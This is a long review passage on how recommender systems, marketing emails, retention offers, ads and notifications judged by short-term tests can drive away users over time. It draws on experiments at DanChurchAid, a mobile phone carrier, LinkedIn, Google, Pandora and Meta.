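In the model, users' chance of leaving depends on this month's quality, not on the quality of earlier recommendations or how long they have been users. Among real long-standing users, habit might delay the losses further. Or they might resent a decline more than newcomers, who never saw the better recommendations, and the harm would show up sooner. Users in the model also never come back after leaving, except as new arrivals. If many of the well-served users did return after a break, the permanent loss would be smaller.

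Ma excludes services with a fixed membership, monopolies whose users have nowhere else to go, and young services still growing very fast. A company that changes its algorithm every few weeks may never reach a steady state. Ma wonders whether a developer could hide the decline indefinitely with a series of short-term boosts, each harmful in the long run.

Nobody has yet shown a deployed system following this path. Ma suggests looking for natural experiments at companies where layoffs or a merger left a recommender with little more than basic maintenance, since it would then drift towards its steady state undisturbed.

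*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them did not see short-run gains turning into long-run losses, or the reverse, as a common problem, and they thought that publications exaggerate it because reversals make more interesting papers. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

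This is good evidence against frequent reversals within a couple of months, but the reversal Ma describes takes longer. In the worked example, a two-month test gives the same wrong answer as a one-month test. Ma says Netflix may take a long time to settle because it bills its customers monthly. Sigerson and colleagues report that retention measures are especially likely to shift after a test of typical length. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its long-run size.

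The experts did say that reversals are more common with changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive money-making in games, and certain pricing tests. The first is close to Ma's subject. According to *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a loss can also go unnoticed without any reversal, since a change may look good at first and neutral later while costing the company money through the users who left in between.

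### Learning only from those who stay

In Ma's model, the new algorithm's treatment of each segment stays fixed however many people leave. In models that add retraining, which brings in the sampling loop described earlier, the people at risk are usually a badly served minority rather than the well-served core that loses out in Ma's example.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models the loop in rounds. In each round, a group gains a fixed number of new members and keeps a share ν of its existing ones, and this share falls as the system's average error for the group rises. The company then retrains the system to minimise average error over all current users, so a smaller group counts for less.

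One group can come to dominate the data even if the groups start out equal. In one simulation, each of two groups gained 1,000 users a round, and the system was about equally accurate for both. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, so retraining favoured the other, and the gap grew. After 500 rounds, nearly all the data came from a single group. In most repetitions, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about round 300.

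Hashimoto and colleagues also work out when an equal split is unstable. Suppose there are k groups of the same size with the same error. For error measures with a single, well-defined best setting, the balance is sure to be unstable if

ρ > k(1 − ν)/|ν′|.

Here ρ measures how strongly a small shift in the mix of users moves error from one group to another when the system retrains, and |ν′| measures how sharply retention drops as error rises. The loop is therefore more likely to run away if the groups want incompatible things and if users tend to leave after a small rise in error. High turnover (a large 1 − ν) makes this less likely, because newcomers keep arriving in equal numbers.

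Suppose half the users want a setting of −1, half want +1, and the system must choose one setting for everyone. The error is the squared distance from what a person wants, and the share who stay is e^(−error). At a setting of 0, everyone has an error of 1 and 37% stay. Here ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so this equilibrium is unstable. If chance raises one group to 51% of users, the setting with the lowest average error moves 0.02 towards what that group wants. The larger group's retention rises to 38.3%, the smaller group's falls to 35.3%, and the larger group makes up 51.1% of users in the next round. The imbalance grows by about a tenth per round at first, and the only other equilibria are settings that suit one group perfectly.

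A company that watches only average accuracy may think things are improving. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can rise in this loop because the badly served group counts for less as it shrinks. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time for half of its users and 60% for the other half is right 75% of the time overall. If the second group shrinks to a tenth of users and its accuracy drops to 50%, overall accuracy rises to 86%.

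The usual fairness rules don't necessarily stop the loop either. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) study systems in which a group that gains share also gets better treatment and keeps more of its members, while the other group keeps fewer. They prove that, in a system that starts out nearly empty, a group whose share begins to fall will keep losing share. This can happen even if the system must, say, approve the same proportion of each group. A rule helps only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the rule has to equalise errors, and equalising approval rates may not help.

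### Groups that dwindle without any initial bias

A group can also shrink because the service offers it less. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues mentioned earlier, a platform has 1,000 users and a single item, such as a video. One group of 496 users has an average interest of 0.7 in the item, and the other group of 504 has an average of 0.3. The system recommends the item to anyone it predicts is more likely than not to click. Users who get the recommendation stay. The others leave, and a newcomer replaces each of them.

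A newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equals that group's share of current users, so if 60% of users are in the first group, a newcomer has a 60% chance of being in it. After 10,000 steps the second group has shrunk to 89 people, or 8.9% of users, and it stays at that size. The remaining members of both groups are the ones who like the item, so the company's data would show a satisfied audience.

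Pagan and colleagues note that the platform starts with almost equal groups, so there is no initial bias against the second group for the loop to amplify. They find it hard to classify the loop as positive or negative. The second group would shrink even if newcomers came equally from both groups, since most of its members never get a recommendation. A much smaller difference between the groups' chances of a recommendation can produce the same kind of drift. When De Pasquale and colleagues reran the example with a 40% chance for one group and 50% for the other, the first group still dwindled.

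*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model, along with some data from a real service. In the model, a service has majority and niche users, and at each visit the system predicts which kind of user is visiting. A correct prediction makes users of that kind a little more likely to visit in future, and a wrong one makes them less likely to. The system learns faster than users change their habits.

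Shashidhar and colleagues prove that the service can't lose both groups, but that it can lose all its niche users if the majority's share is above a threshold. When both groups currently visit equally often, the threshold is

p* = 1/(1 + s),

where s measures how similar the two groups look in the data, relative to how distinctive the niche group is. If s is 0.25, the niche group starts to drift away once the majority makes up more than 80% of users. If s is 0.5, this happens at 67%. If s is zero or negative, the system can tell the groups apart well enough to keep both, whatever their sizes.

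They then fitted the model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Listeners with niche tastes had left at a higher rate than other listeners, which is consistent with the model but doesn't prove that the loop drove them out. They might have left for other reasons, such as a catalogue that lacked the music they wanted.

Long-standing customers could be in either the minority or the majority. If a music service starts out with jazz enthusiasts and later attracts a mass audience for pop, its earliest users become a niche group, and the system may serve them worse as it grows. If the earliest users are part of the mainstream, this loop won't drive them away, but the one in Ma's model might. None of these models of shrinking groups tracks how long users have been customers, so we can't use them to determine which case is more common.

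### A remedy that could cost the core

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the system for the people it serves worst instead of for the average user. Their method ignores users for whom the system's error is below a certain level and gives extra weight to those far above it. The company doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to, only roughly how small a group it wants to protect. In the simulation where one group had collapsed, this kept accuracy for the worse-off group at about 80%. One drawback is that people who supply bad data, by accident or on purpose, can look just like a badly served minority.

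They also tested the method on people, using an autocomplete tool that suggests the next word. They trained versions of it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. Then 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, used it to copy out tweets in one dialect or the other. For the African-American English tweets, the new training method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they would keep using the tool from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

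The workers stated their intentions after a single session, in which they typed in an assigned dialect that may not have been their own. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds from these answers because running the full loop with real users would have cost too much. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports that an attempt to help users with few matches on a live job-matching platform had an inconclusive effect on churn.

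The trouble in Ma's example also comes from a change that helps badly served users a lot and makes everyone else slightly worse off. A company that adopted the remedy and checked it with a short test could keep a minority who would have left, but lose more long-standing users than it saved. The result would depend on how long the majority typically stayed before the change. If they stayed for years, even a small rise in their monthly chance of leaving could outweigh the gain.

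## Experiments with marketing email and retention offers

A small rise in the chance of leaving also matters on a mailing list, where every message is another opportunity to unsubscribe. Email is easier to study than a feed because a company can send an extra message to a random group and count how many people buy and how many unsubscribe.

### How a system over-mails its best readers

The numbers in this example are invented. One reader in ten is devoted and opens 60% of a company's weekly emails, while the others open 6%. Each open is worth 10 cents to the company, and each email has a 0.2% chance of making its recipient unsubscribe. The weekly email therefore earns 6 cents from a devoted reader and 0.6 cents from an ordinary one. Over five years, allowing for unsubscribes, a devoted reader is worth about $12 and an ordinary reader about $1.20. The average across the list is $2.30.

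The company now uses software to choose who gets a second email each week. People open second emails a third as often as first ones, so devoted readers open 20% of them and ordinary readers 2%. The engineers set the cost of losing any reader at the average, $2.30, which makes the expected cost of an email about half a cent. The software therefore sends second emails to devoted readers, which earn 2 cents each, but not to ordinary readers, which would earn only 0.2 cents.

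But losing a devoted reader actually costs $12, and 0.2% of $12 is 2.4 cents, so the company loses money on the emails that look most profitable. Devoted readers also open 0.8 emails per week, up from 0.6, and a model that counts recent opens may treat this as growing interest and send a third email.

The engineers could fix this by setting a separate unsubscribe penalty for each reader, but they would need good data on who unsubscribes and why. At an unsubscribe rate of 0.2%, a mailing to 1,000 devoted readers produces about two unsubscribes. An A/B test would need about 39,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, but only about 6,500 to have the same chance of detecting a rise in opens from 20% to 22%.

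Reporting unsubscribes per email can make the problem even harder to see. Suppose, in another invented example, that a company sends one email a week and 0.2% of readers unsubscribe after each. After a year, 0.998^52, or 90.1%, of them remain, a loss of 9.9%. The company then moves to five emails a week, and the unsubscribe rate falls by a quarter, to 0.15% per email. After a year at this rate, 0.9985^260, or 67.7%, remain, so the yearly loss has more than tripled to 32.3%.

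This could still benefit the company. The average reader stays for 500 emails over 9.6 years at the old rate, and for 667 emails over 2.6 years at the new one. If every email were as useful as the first, the company would get more out of each reader, and sooner. But if people read one email a week no matter how many arrive, it would get 133 weeks of reading from each person instead of 500.

### What a single reminder costs

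*The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) measured the gain and the loss from an extra email in an experiment with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity. In May 2013, the charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money for poor children in Africa. It sent a random half of them a reminder a week later, unless they had already given or unsubscribed.

| | One email | Email and reminder |
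|---|---|---|
| Past donors | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave money | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder led to 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribes, or about eight unsubscribes for each extra donor. The rise in unsubscribes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in donors is less certain (p = 0.066). The unsubscribe rate per email would again have been misleading, because it was lower in the reminder group (about 1.85% of roughly 17,200 emails) than in the group that got one email.

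The people who unsubscribed had been less likely to donate than those who stayed. Before the experiment, 1.6% of them gave in a typical month, compared with 2.4% of those who stayed. After unsubscribing, they could still give by text message, by bank transfer or in the charity's shops. Giving later fell in both groups. It fell by 0.62 kroner a month more among those who had unsubscribed, but that difference could be due to chance.

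Damgaard and Gravert used this estimate to calculate what an ordinary monthly appeal is worth to the charity. The appeal immediately raises 1.38 kroner per recipient. The later loss from unsubscribes is 0.20 kroner if the charity discounts future donations at 20% a year. At 2%, the loss is 1.13 kroner, which cancels most of the immediate gain. At 10%, the net gain is 1 krone, or about $0.18.

Damgaard and Gravert estimate from unsubscriptions that an appeal costs each recipient 12.95 kroner ($2.35) in annoyance. This outweighs the satisfaction of the few who give, leaving recipients worse off overall. The estimate relies on a model in which people plan a year ahead and weigh future annoyance against future chances to donate, so it is much less certain than the counts of donors and unsubscribers.

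A July 2015 experiment tested whether people unsubscribe because of the emails they expect to get. The charity sent another appeal to about 43,500 past donors. It told one random group to expect an email about once a month, and another that it would send only one in the next three months. The two versions differed by a single sentence. In the first group 71 people unsubscribed, compared with 44 in the second, out of about 14,500 in each. Giving was about the same.

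The benefit may not have lasted. When the charity sent its next email four weeks later, 90 people unsubscribed from the group that had been promised fewer emails, compared with 70 from the other group. Over the two mailings, the totals were 134 and 141 respectively. The difference in the second mailing could be due to chance, but the promise may mostly have delayed unsubscribing.

Damgaard and Gravert do report one result by tenure. In 2015, each additional month on the email list was associated with about a 0.015 percentage point lower chance of unsubscribing. The overall unsubscribe rate had fallen from 2.9% in the first experiment to 0.4% in the second, and they suggest that people who disliked the emails had already left. The tenure result therefore doesn't show that people become more tolerant of the emails over time.

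The reported results of the two experiments don't show whether an extra email does more or less harm to long-standing subscribers. Everyone in the 2013 experiment had been on the email list for only a month, though many had donated years earlier. Both experiments also left out donors with a monthly direct debit, who were probably the most committed.

### When more email keeps customers

People can also cancel a service because they have forgotten what they are paying for, and an email can remind them. Wang, Lu and Shi (2022), in *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?*, followed 4,077 new subscribers to a US car wash chain, who paid a flat monthly fee for unlimited washes. The chain sent everyone two emails in the first month, with company news and a reminder of the subscription. In the second month, it sent two more to 2,451 randomly chosen subscribers and none to the other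 1,626.

Five months after the extra emails began, the share of people still subscribed was 7.4 percentage points higher in the group that got them. Their odds of leaving in a given half-month (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying) were 26.3% lower. Those who stayed also washed their cars 7% more often.

The extra emails helped most with frequent users, who had visited more than four times beforehand. Their odds of leaving fell by 35.3%, compared with 20.5% for less frequent users. When users were grouped by plan, the odds fell most for those on the most expensive plan, by 40.7%. This is good evidence against any general claim that email drives away the keenest customers. It is only weak evidence about long-standing customers, though, because nobody had subscribed for more than two months when the extra emails began. Two emails a month is also very few, and the second already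 had a weaker effect on visits than the first.

Each wash cost the chain between $3.48 and $4.11, so better retention did not always increase profit. Wang and colleagues estimated how the lifetime profit from each subscriber would change if the emails continued indefinitely.

| Plan and use | Chance of leaving per half-month, without and with extra emails | Change in lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|
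| Basic, infrequent | 3.95%, 3.81% | −$10.30 |
| Basic, frequent | 2.89%, 1.94% | −$102.30 |
| Middle, infrequent | 4.29%, 3.87% | +$1.00 |
| Middle, frequent | 3.71%, 2.68% | −$12.00 |
| Top, infrequent | 6.94%, 3.73% | +$144.50 |
| Top, frequent | 5.49%, 3.22% | +$60.00 |

A frequent user on the basic plan pays about $7.50 per half-month and washes a car 2.4 times at $3.48 a wash, so the chain loses about 85 cents. With the emails, the same person comes 2.89 times, the loss grows to $2.56, and it continues for longer because the person is slower to cancel. (The article's text attributes only $72.80 of the lifetime loss to the emails, but its own formula gives the full $102.30.)

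These estimates are rough. For four of the six groups, the 95% confidence interval includes both gains and losses. The calculation also assumes that the emails keep working equally well for as long as someone subscribes, despite the signs of fatigue after the second email.

The customers who cost the chain money weren't worse off, since they were getting more washes for the same fee. The company's response could still harm them. Wang and colleagues recommend emailing only the profitable groups, and changing prices or limiting use on the basic plan. A system tuned for retention would send these frequent users more email, while one tuned for profit might learn to stop trying to keep them.

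Practical help can also keep new customers. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* reports on a 2011 experiment at a cloud computing provider, which gave 366 of its 2,673 new customers initial guidance on basic features. The guidance halved the number who left in the first week. Customers who received it also asked about a fifth fewer questions that week, so it seems to have solved a problem they had.

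### A retention offer that raised churn

More established customers reacted very differently in an experiment described in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016). It included 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company who had joined more than seven months earlier and had spent over $47 in each of the last three months. All of them regularly used more than their plan included and would have saved money on a larger one.

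The company phoned 54,089 of these customers, chosen at random, to recommend a larger plan and offer them $15 of credit a month for three months if they switched. It didn't contact the other 10,058. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers it phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the rest, so a campaign meant to prevent churn caused roughly 1,900 extra departures.

Ascarza and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the call may have shown customers how easy it was to switch plans, leading some to look at competitors too. Even customers who turned down the offer were more likely than the control group to change plans later (8.2% against 6.5%), but the data don't show where the customers who left went, so the link to competitors is a guess. The second is that the call may have drawn attention to how much customers had been overspending.

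The calls raised churn most among customers who already showed signs of leaving. The increase was 4.6 percentage points among customers whose spending had been falling and 2.4 points among the rest. It was 4.8 points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month and 2.7 points among the rest. A system that sends retention offers to the customers at highest risk could therefore pick the people most likely to react badly. In one group, whose spending was steady and only a little above their plan's allowance, churn was slightly lower after the call (8.1% against 8.8%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

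Automatic tuning could also expand a campaign like this despite the harm it did. Only 828 people accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. If a system measured only the customers who accepted, it would record a success and phone more people. The harm was among the 53,261 who didn't accept, of whom 10.1% left.

Another campaign suggests that contact alone was not what unsettled people. At about the same time, the company texted other customers to offer a discounted phone in return for an 18-month contract. Among those who turned it down, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is only a partial check, since these customers had a different kind of plan and the comparison leaves out everyone who accepted.

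The customers in this experiment come closest to being loyal of any here, since all were fairly heavy spenders with at least seven months' tenure. But Ascarza and colleagues break the results down by spending patterns, not tenure, and had no newer customers for comparison. The experiment also used a single round of phone calls rather than a stream of automatic emails. An email that prompts people to review what they pay could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

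Calls to customers at risk of leaving don't always backfire. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised experiment in which a company's calls raised the lifetime value of likely churners by 2.1%. When the company also put their friends on the list to be called, the gain was 6.4%. Whether a retention offer works seems to depend a lot on what it makes the customer think about.

### How the best frequency varies between customers

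None of these experiments compares several email frequencies for different kinds of customer. In *Dynamically Managing a Profitable Email Marketing Program*, Zhang, Kumar and Cosguner (2017) tried to make that comparison with a statistical model rather than an experiment. They fitted the model to 39 months of records on 200 customers of a US home improvement retailer, covering about 53,800 emails and 5,300 purchases, and used it to estimate which frequency would earn the most from customers in different behavioral states.

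According to *The optimal email marketing frequency*, a summary by the newsletter Science Says, the best number of emails a month was five to seven for heavy buyers, six to ten for medium buyers and 12 to 14 for people who bought less often. A system that sends the most email to the best customers would do the opposite. The suggested reason is that frequent buyers already know what the shop sells and may ignore its emails, while occasional buyers are still looking for information. If so, the people who buy the most may not open the most emails, and a system tuned for opens would not necessarily send too many to the best buyers.

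According to the model, if the retailer had to email every customer equally often, the most profitable frequency would be seven emails a month. Sending four would cut lifetime profit per customer by 32% and sending ten would cut it by 16%, so sending three too few would lose twice as much profit as sending three too many.

The retailer was already sending each customer an average of about 6.9 emails a month, almost exactly the single best frequency. The 12 to 14 emails recommended for occasional buyers is about twice that average. The retailer may also have had reasons for emailing some customers more than others, and those reasons could themselves affect purchases. Randomly assigning customers to different frequencies would show which works best much more reliably than the records of 200 customers can.

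### LinkedIn's attempts to send the right amount

By 2015, LinkedIn's emails had become a joke on late-night television. Word to the Wise's *LinkedIn addresses frequency issues* (2015) repeats a Twitter joke that lists steps for stopping the emails, going from unsubscribing to deleting your email account and selling your house. Nieman Lab's *People may hate LinkedIn but they're still writing a lot of stuff* (2015) took an informal look at Google searches, which suggested that annoyance had grown every month that year.

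In late July, LinkedIn announced that it had cut four of every ten emails it used to send. Groden (2015) explains in *LinkedIn is making a big change people have wanted for years* that the company now bundled invitations to connect into a weekly digest for members who received many of them, and did much the same with group updates. LinkedIn also said that complaints had already halved, according to The Independent's *LinkedIn responds to complaints about too many emails*.

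If email fell by 40% and complaints by 50%, complaints per email fell by only a sixth, so most of the drop is what you'd expect from sending less of the same kind of email. The figure also comes from the company's own before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised test, and it covers complaints, not how many members stayed.

Some people wanted the emails that LinkedIn cut. ClickZ's *LinkedIn is Sending Less Email* was written by someone who had read one "religiously" every morning and wondered where it had gone, though most colleagues hadn't noticed any change. One anecdote can't show how common this was, but it shows that a general cut can make the service worse for a devoted reader.

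LinkedIn then moved towards setting email volume for each member. By November the cut had reached roughly 50%, and The Next Web's *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email* (2015) describes a new system called Air Traffic Controller. It set daily and monthly limits and checked whether members were logged in, so that LinkedIn didn't email them about things they were probably already seeing on the site. *Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) presents a cost-benefit analysis of sending an email and an algorithm for controlling volume, which LinkedIn A/B tested. It warns that too many irrelevant messages can make email less effective and give people a poor opinion of the service.

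The system that Wei and colleagues described in 2024 handles only marketing email, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 2015 cut. To keep total unsubscribes under its cap, the system in effect applies a single penalty for an unsubscribe and subtracts the expected penalty from the value of each email. The penalty is the same whether the member joined ten years ago or last month. If long-standing members are worth more to keep, the system could make the same mistake as the software in the invented example.

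Wei and colleagues simulated the new system on historical data before launching it. Compared with the old ranking rule, it sent 9% more email, raised expected long-term value by 7%, and lowered the unsubscribe rate by 8%. Part of the extra email came from adding members who resembled the people on the marketers' original lists. Without those additions, the system would have lowered the unsubscribe rate by 9% but raised expected long-term value by only 2%.

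They then ran a live A/B test with a third group, which kept the old ranking rule but used the longer lists.

| Change from the old system | Old ranking, longer lists | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | +9.4% | +8.4% |
| Members who unsubscribed | +8.1% | +1.5% |
| Predicted one-year value | no detectable change | +2.2% |

With the old ranking, the extra email increased unsubscribes and produced no detectable gain in value. The new system did much better with nearly as much extra email, so choosing the right recipients mattered. Still, more members unsubscribed than under the old system. A team tracking only unsubscribes per email, which fell by about 6%, would have missed this increase.

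For business products, predicted value rose by 13.2%, and the value LinkedIn recorded over the first three months rose by 23.7%. For consumer products, neither figure changed detectably. Both measures left out the value of keeping a member on the list for future emails.

Wei and colleagues don't break the results down by tenure or activity, although their simulation gives a good reason to do so. Under the new system, about 2.6 times as many members as before received no email, while 16% more received two or more. The members who got more email could have been LinkedIn's most loyal or those most likely to buy an expensive business product.

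## Long-running experiments with notifications and advertising

LinkedIn's live test counted the members who unsubscribed while it was running, but it couldn't show how the others would behave a year later. Most tests have this problem because they are short. Sigerson and colleagues put the typical length at three days to three months, though at least seven platforms have run some single-feature experiments for three months or more.

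Many of the long experiments that companies have published concern advertising or notifications. An extra ad or notification is like an extra email in that it usually brings the company a small gain right away, while any annoyance builds up slowly. If short-term gains often turn into losses, we should see it in these experiments.

### How Google measured what users learn from ads

Google's search-ads team wanted to know how the ads people see affect their willingness to click on later ones. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) distinguish the effect a company observes during an experiment from the final effect, after users have changed their behaviour in response. In a companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they call a fall in people's willingness to click "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

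Running an A/B test for months can show whether the gap between the groups changes, but user learning is only one possible cause. Suppose a version with more ads gets 40% more ad clicks than the usual one in March and 37% more in June. Users may have learned to ignore ads, there may have been fewer good ads to show in June, or another team may have altered the page. Hohnhold and colleagues found that learned changes were often much smaller than the immediate effect of the extra ads, and that no statistical adjustment could reliably separate the two.

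The post-period method measures how the ads people have seen affect their later clicking. Two groups first see the same ads, to check that they behave alike. One group then gets the new version for several months while the other keeps the old one. Finally, both groups see the same ads again, so any difference in clicking must come from what they saw before. If the group that had more ads now clicks on 9.5% of pages and the other group on 10%, the extra ads have made people about 5% less willing to click.

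This method produces no result until the treatment has ended, so Google added a companion experiment. The company assigns people to groups by cookie, a small file that identifies a browser. Each day, it picks a new random sample of cookies from a large pool that normally gets the old version, and shows them the new version for that day only. It then compares this sample with the cookies that have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same thing on the same day, so the difference between them reflects only their past exposure, and the team can track its growth daily.

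Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new steady level, roughly along the curve

learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−rt)),

with the same learning rate r for all ten. If people covered 2% of the remaining distance each day, for example, a two-week test would capture only 25% of the final effect, and a 90-day test would capture 84%.

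Hohnhold and colleagues found that people became more willing to click on ads after viewing or clicking on good ones, and less willing after bad ones. They measured quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. A bad ad can therefore reduce clicks on later, better ads. This could start a positive feedback loop. If a company responds to falling clicks by showing more ads to make up the lost income, and the additional ads are worse, people will click even less.

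In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, and it later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over about two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business but give no figures for either.

The experiments are strong evidence that a short test can overstate the value of extra ads. They are weaker evidence about churn, because they measured whether people clicked on ads, not whether they stopped using Google. People also delete cookies, so the cookies that last for months may belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the results so well. They report only group averages, with no breakdown by tenure or activity.

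### Regular and occasional users on LinkedIn

LinkedIn used both of Google's designs to study ads in its mobile feed, and it did look at activity. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine; the usual gap was six. About a million members stayed on each setting for roughly three months. Another 50 million or so had a 0.42% chance of getting an altered setting at any given time, so their behaviour showed the immediate reaction.

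More ads lowered both the share of ads that people clicked on and their interactions with the feed. The changes that built up over time were much smaller than the immediate ones and were concentrated among less active members. At first, the share of ads clicked changed two to three times as much for people who visited every day as for people who hadn't visited for a month. After that, the daily visitors' behaviour hardly changed, while the others' response gradually caught up. The total number of interactions with the feed didn't change further in the long term, but the number of members who interacted at all did, probably because of the occasional visitors.

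In this case, a short test would have measured the effect on the most regular users fairly accurately and missed more of the effect on everyone else. That counts against the idea that slow, hidden losses fall mainly on heavy users. But most of the long-term effects were still growing after three months, and the most active users aren't necessarily those who have been users the longest.

### Twenty-one months of audio ads on Pandora

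The internet radio service Pandora ran a much longer test. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyse nearly 35 million people who used its free version between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned 1% of listeners to each of nine groups and 10% to a control group, and it also assigned new listeners at random as they signed up. Each of the nine groups heard a different combination of break frequency (three, four or six an hour) and ads per break (one, two, or alternating between one and two for an average of 1.5).

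The heaviest schedule allowed 12 ads an hour and the lightest three. The range people actually heard was narrower, because Pandora didn't always have an ad to play and the experiment changed only its mobile apps. The table shows how much each group listened in the final month compared with the control group, with the average number of ads heard per hour in brackets.

| Breaks per hour | 1 ad per break | 1.5 ads per break | 2 ads per break |
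|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.8% (2.7) | +0.7% (3.2) | −0.2% (3.7) |
| 4 | +1.1% (3.1) | −0.2% (3.6) | −1.8% (4.3) |
| 6 | −0.1% (3.6) | −1.4% (4.3) | −2.9% (5.0) |

The group with four breaks of 1.5 ads had the same schedule as the control group, so its −0.2% indicates roughly how much chance affects the figures. Listening fell almost linearly, by 2.1% for each additional ad per hour. It mattered little whether the ads came in a few long breaks or many short ones.

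The effect of ads on listening took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and by about 0.07% by the end of the experiment. A test lasting a month or two could therefore have underestimated the loss by a factor of three. An automatic tuning system that tried one small increase after another and judged each within a month would measure only about a third of the loss each time.

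Goli and colleagues also broke down the loss in listening hours. About 18% of it came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people not using it at all in the final month. Around 41% of everyone in the experiment was still listening that month. One more ad per hour reduced the number of listeners that month by roughly 3,800 per million people.

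But the short-term gain didn't reverse. Listeners given the most ads heard 38% more per hour and listened 2.9% less, so they still heard about a third more ads in total. A short test would have correctly shown an increase but misstated its size. Whether the extra ads benefited Pandora would also depend on what advertisers paid, and Goli and colleagues had agreed with the company not to discuss the implications for its policy.

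Pandora sold an ad-free version for $4.99 a month, and people who heard more ads were more likely to buy it. Price (2018), in *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads*, reports from an earlier version of the study that older listeners were as likely to pay as to stop listening. A company that tracked only subscriptions would count the new subscribers as more loyal, although some of them were paying to avoid the ads it had added.

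When Goli and colleagues analysed Pandora's ordinary records without using the random groups, several standard methods gave the misleading result that more ads would reduce subscriptions. Advertisers pay to reach particular audiences, so the number of ads a person hears depends partly on their age and city, which also affect how much they listen and what they buy.

A second Pandora experiment changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) again found that listening took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions took less than six months. They also used machine learning to work out who should get more ads and who fewer. According to Goli and colleagues, such a system could raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits, but possibly at listeners' expense. It might well pick out people who liked Pandora enough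 to pay rather than leave. This is a guess about loyal listeners, since the first experiment's published results are broken down by listeners' age, not by how long they had used Pandora.

### Fewer notifications at Facebook and Instagram

The evidence on notifications is thinner. Much of it comes from short accounts by the companies themselves, which often give the direction of a result but not its size or margin of error. Companies are also more likely to publicise changes that worked.

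Facebook's notification test is the clearest case of an effect that reversed over time. For more than a year, the company sent a group of users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group. Meta's analytics team also reported higher satisfaction in the title of its 2022 post about the change. A team that judged the change on its first few weeks would probably have dropped it.

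Sigerson and colleagues don't report the size of either effect or which users changed. People may have paid more attention to notifications once most of them were worth reading, or fewer people may have turned them off. These explanations have different implications for loyal users, and the published result doesn't show which is right.

A gain can also shrink without reversing. At Pinterest, an experiment with badges (markers on an app's icon that signal something new) raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after it began. The increase later fell to 2.5% but persisted in a test that lasted more than a year.

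Notifications make short-term measures especially easy to distort. At a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues, one expert gave the example of a company that notices that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but that activity may no longer predict activity on day 60. An automatic system could arrive at the same tactic without anyone intending it.

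In 2022, Meta described how Instagram sent users a daily notification listing new stories (posts that disappear after a day). A model predicted each person's chance of clicking, and the system dropped the notification if the chance was too low. This raised the click rate, but a large share of the notifications went to people who were already quite active and would often have seen the stories anyway.

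The company therefore began to estimate what each notification changed:

effect = chance of being active if Instagram sends it − chance of being active if it doesn't.

Suppose a daily user has a 97% chance of being active with the notification and 96% without it, while an occasional user has a 30% chance with it and 22% without it. The daily user may be far more likely to click, but the notification raises the occasional user's chance of being active by eight percentage points, compared with one point for the daily user.

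Nobody can observe the same person both getting and not getting a notification, so Meta sent or dropped notifications at random, with a 50% chance of each, and trained a model on the results. The new system ranks notifications by their estimated effect and sends only a fixed share of them, taken from the top of the ranking. Meta says the new system sent substantially fewer notifications than the old one with no decline in engagement.

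This is good evidence that tuning for clicks can direct messages to active users who don't need them. It doesn't show that those users were annoyed before or happier afterwards, because Meta reports neither satisfaction nor retention and gives no separate results for active users. The new target is also incomplete, because it measures whether a notification brings someone back but not whether that person later turns notifications off.

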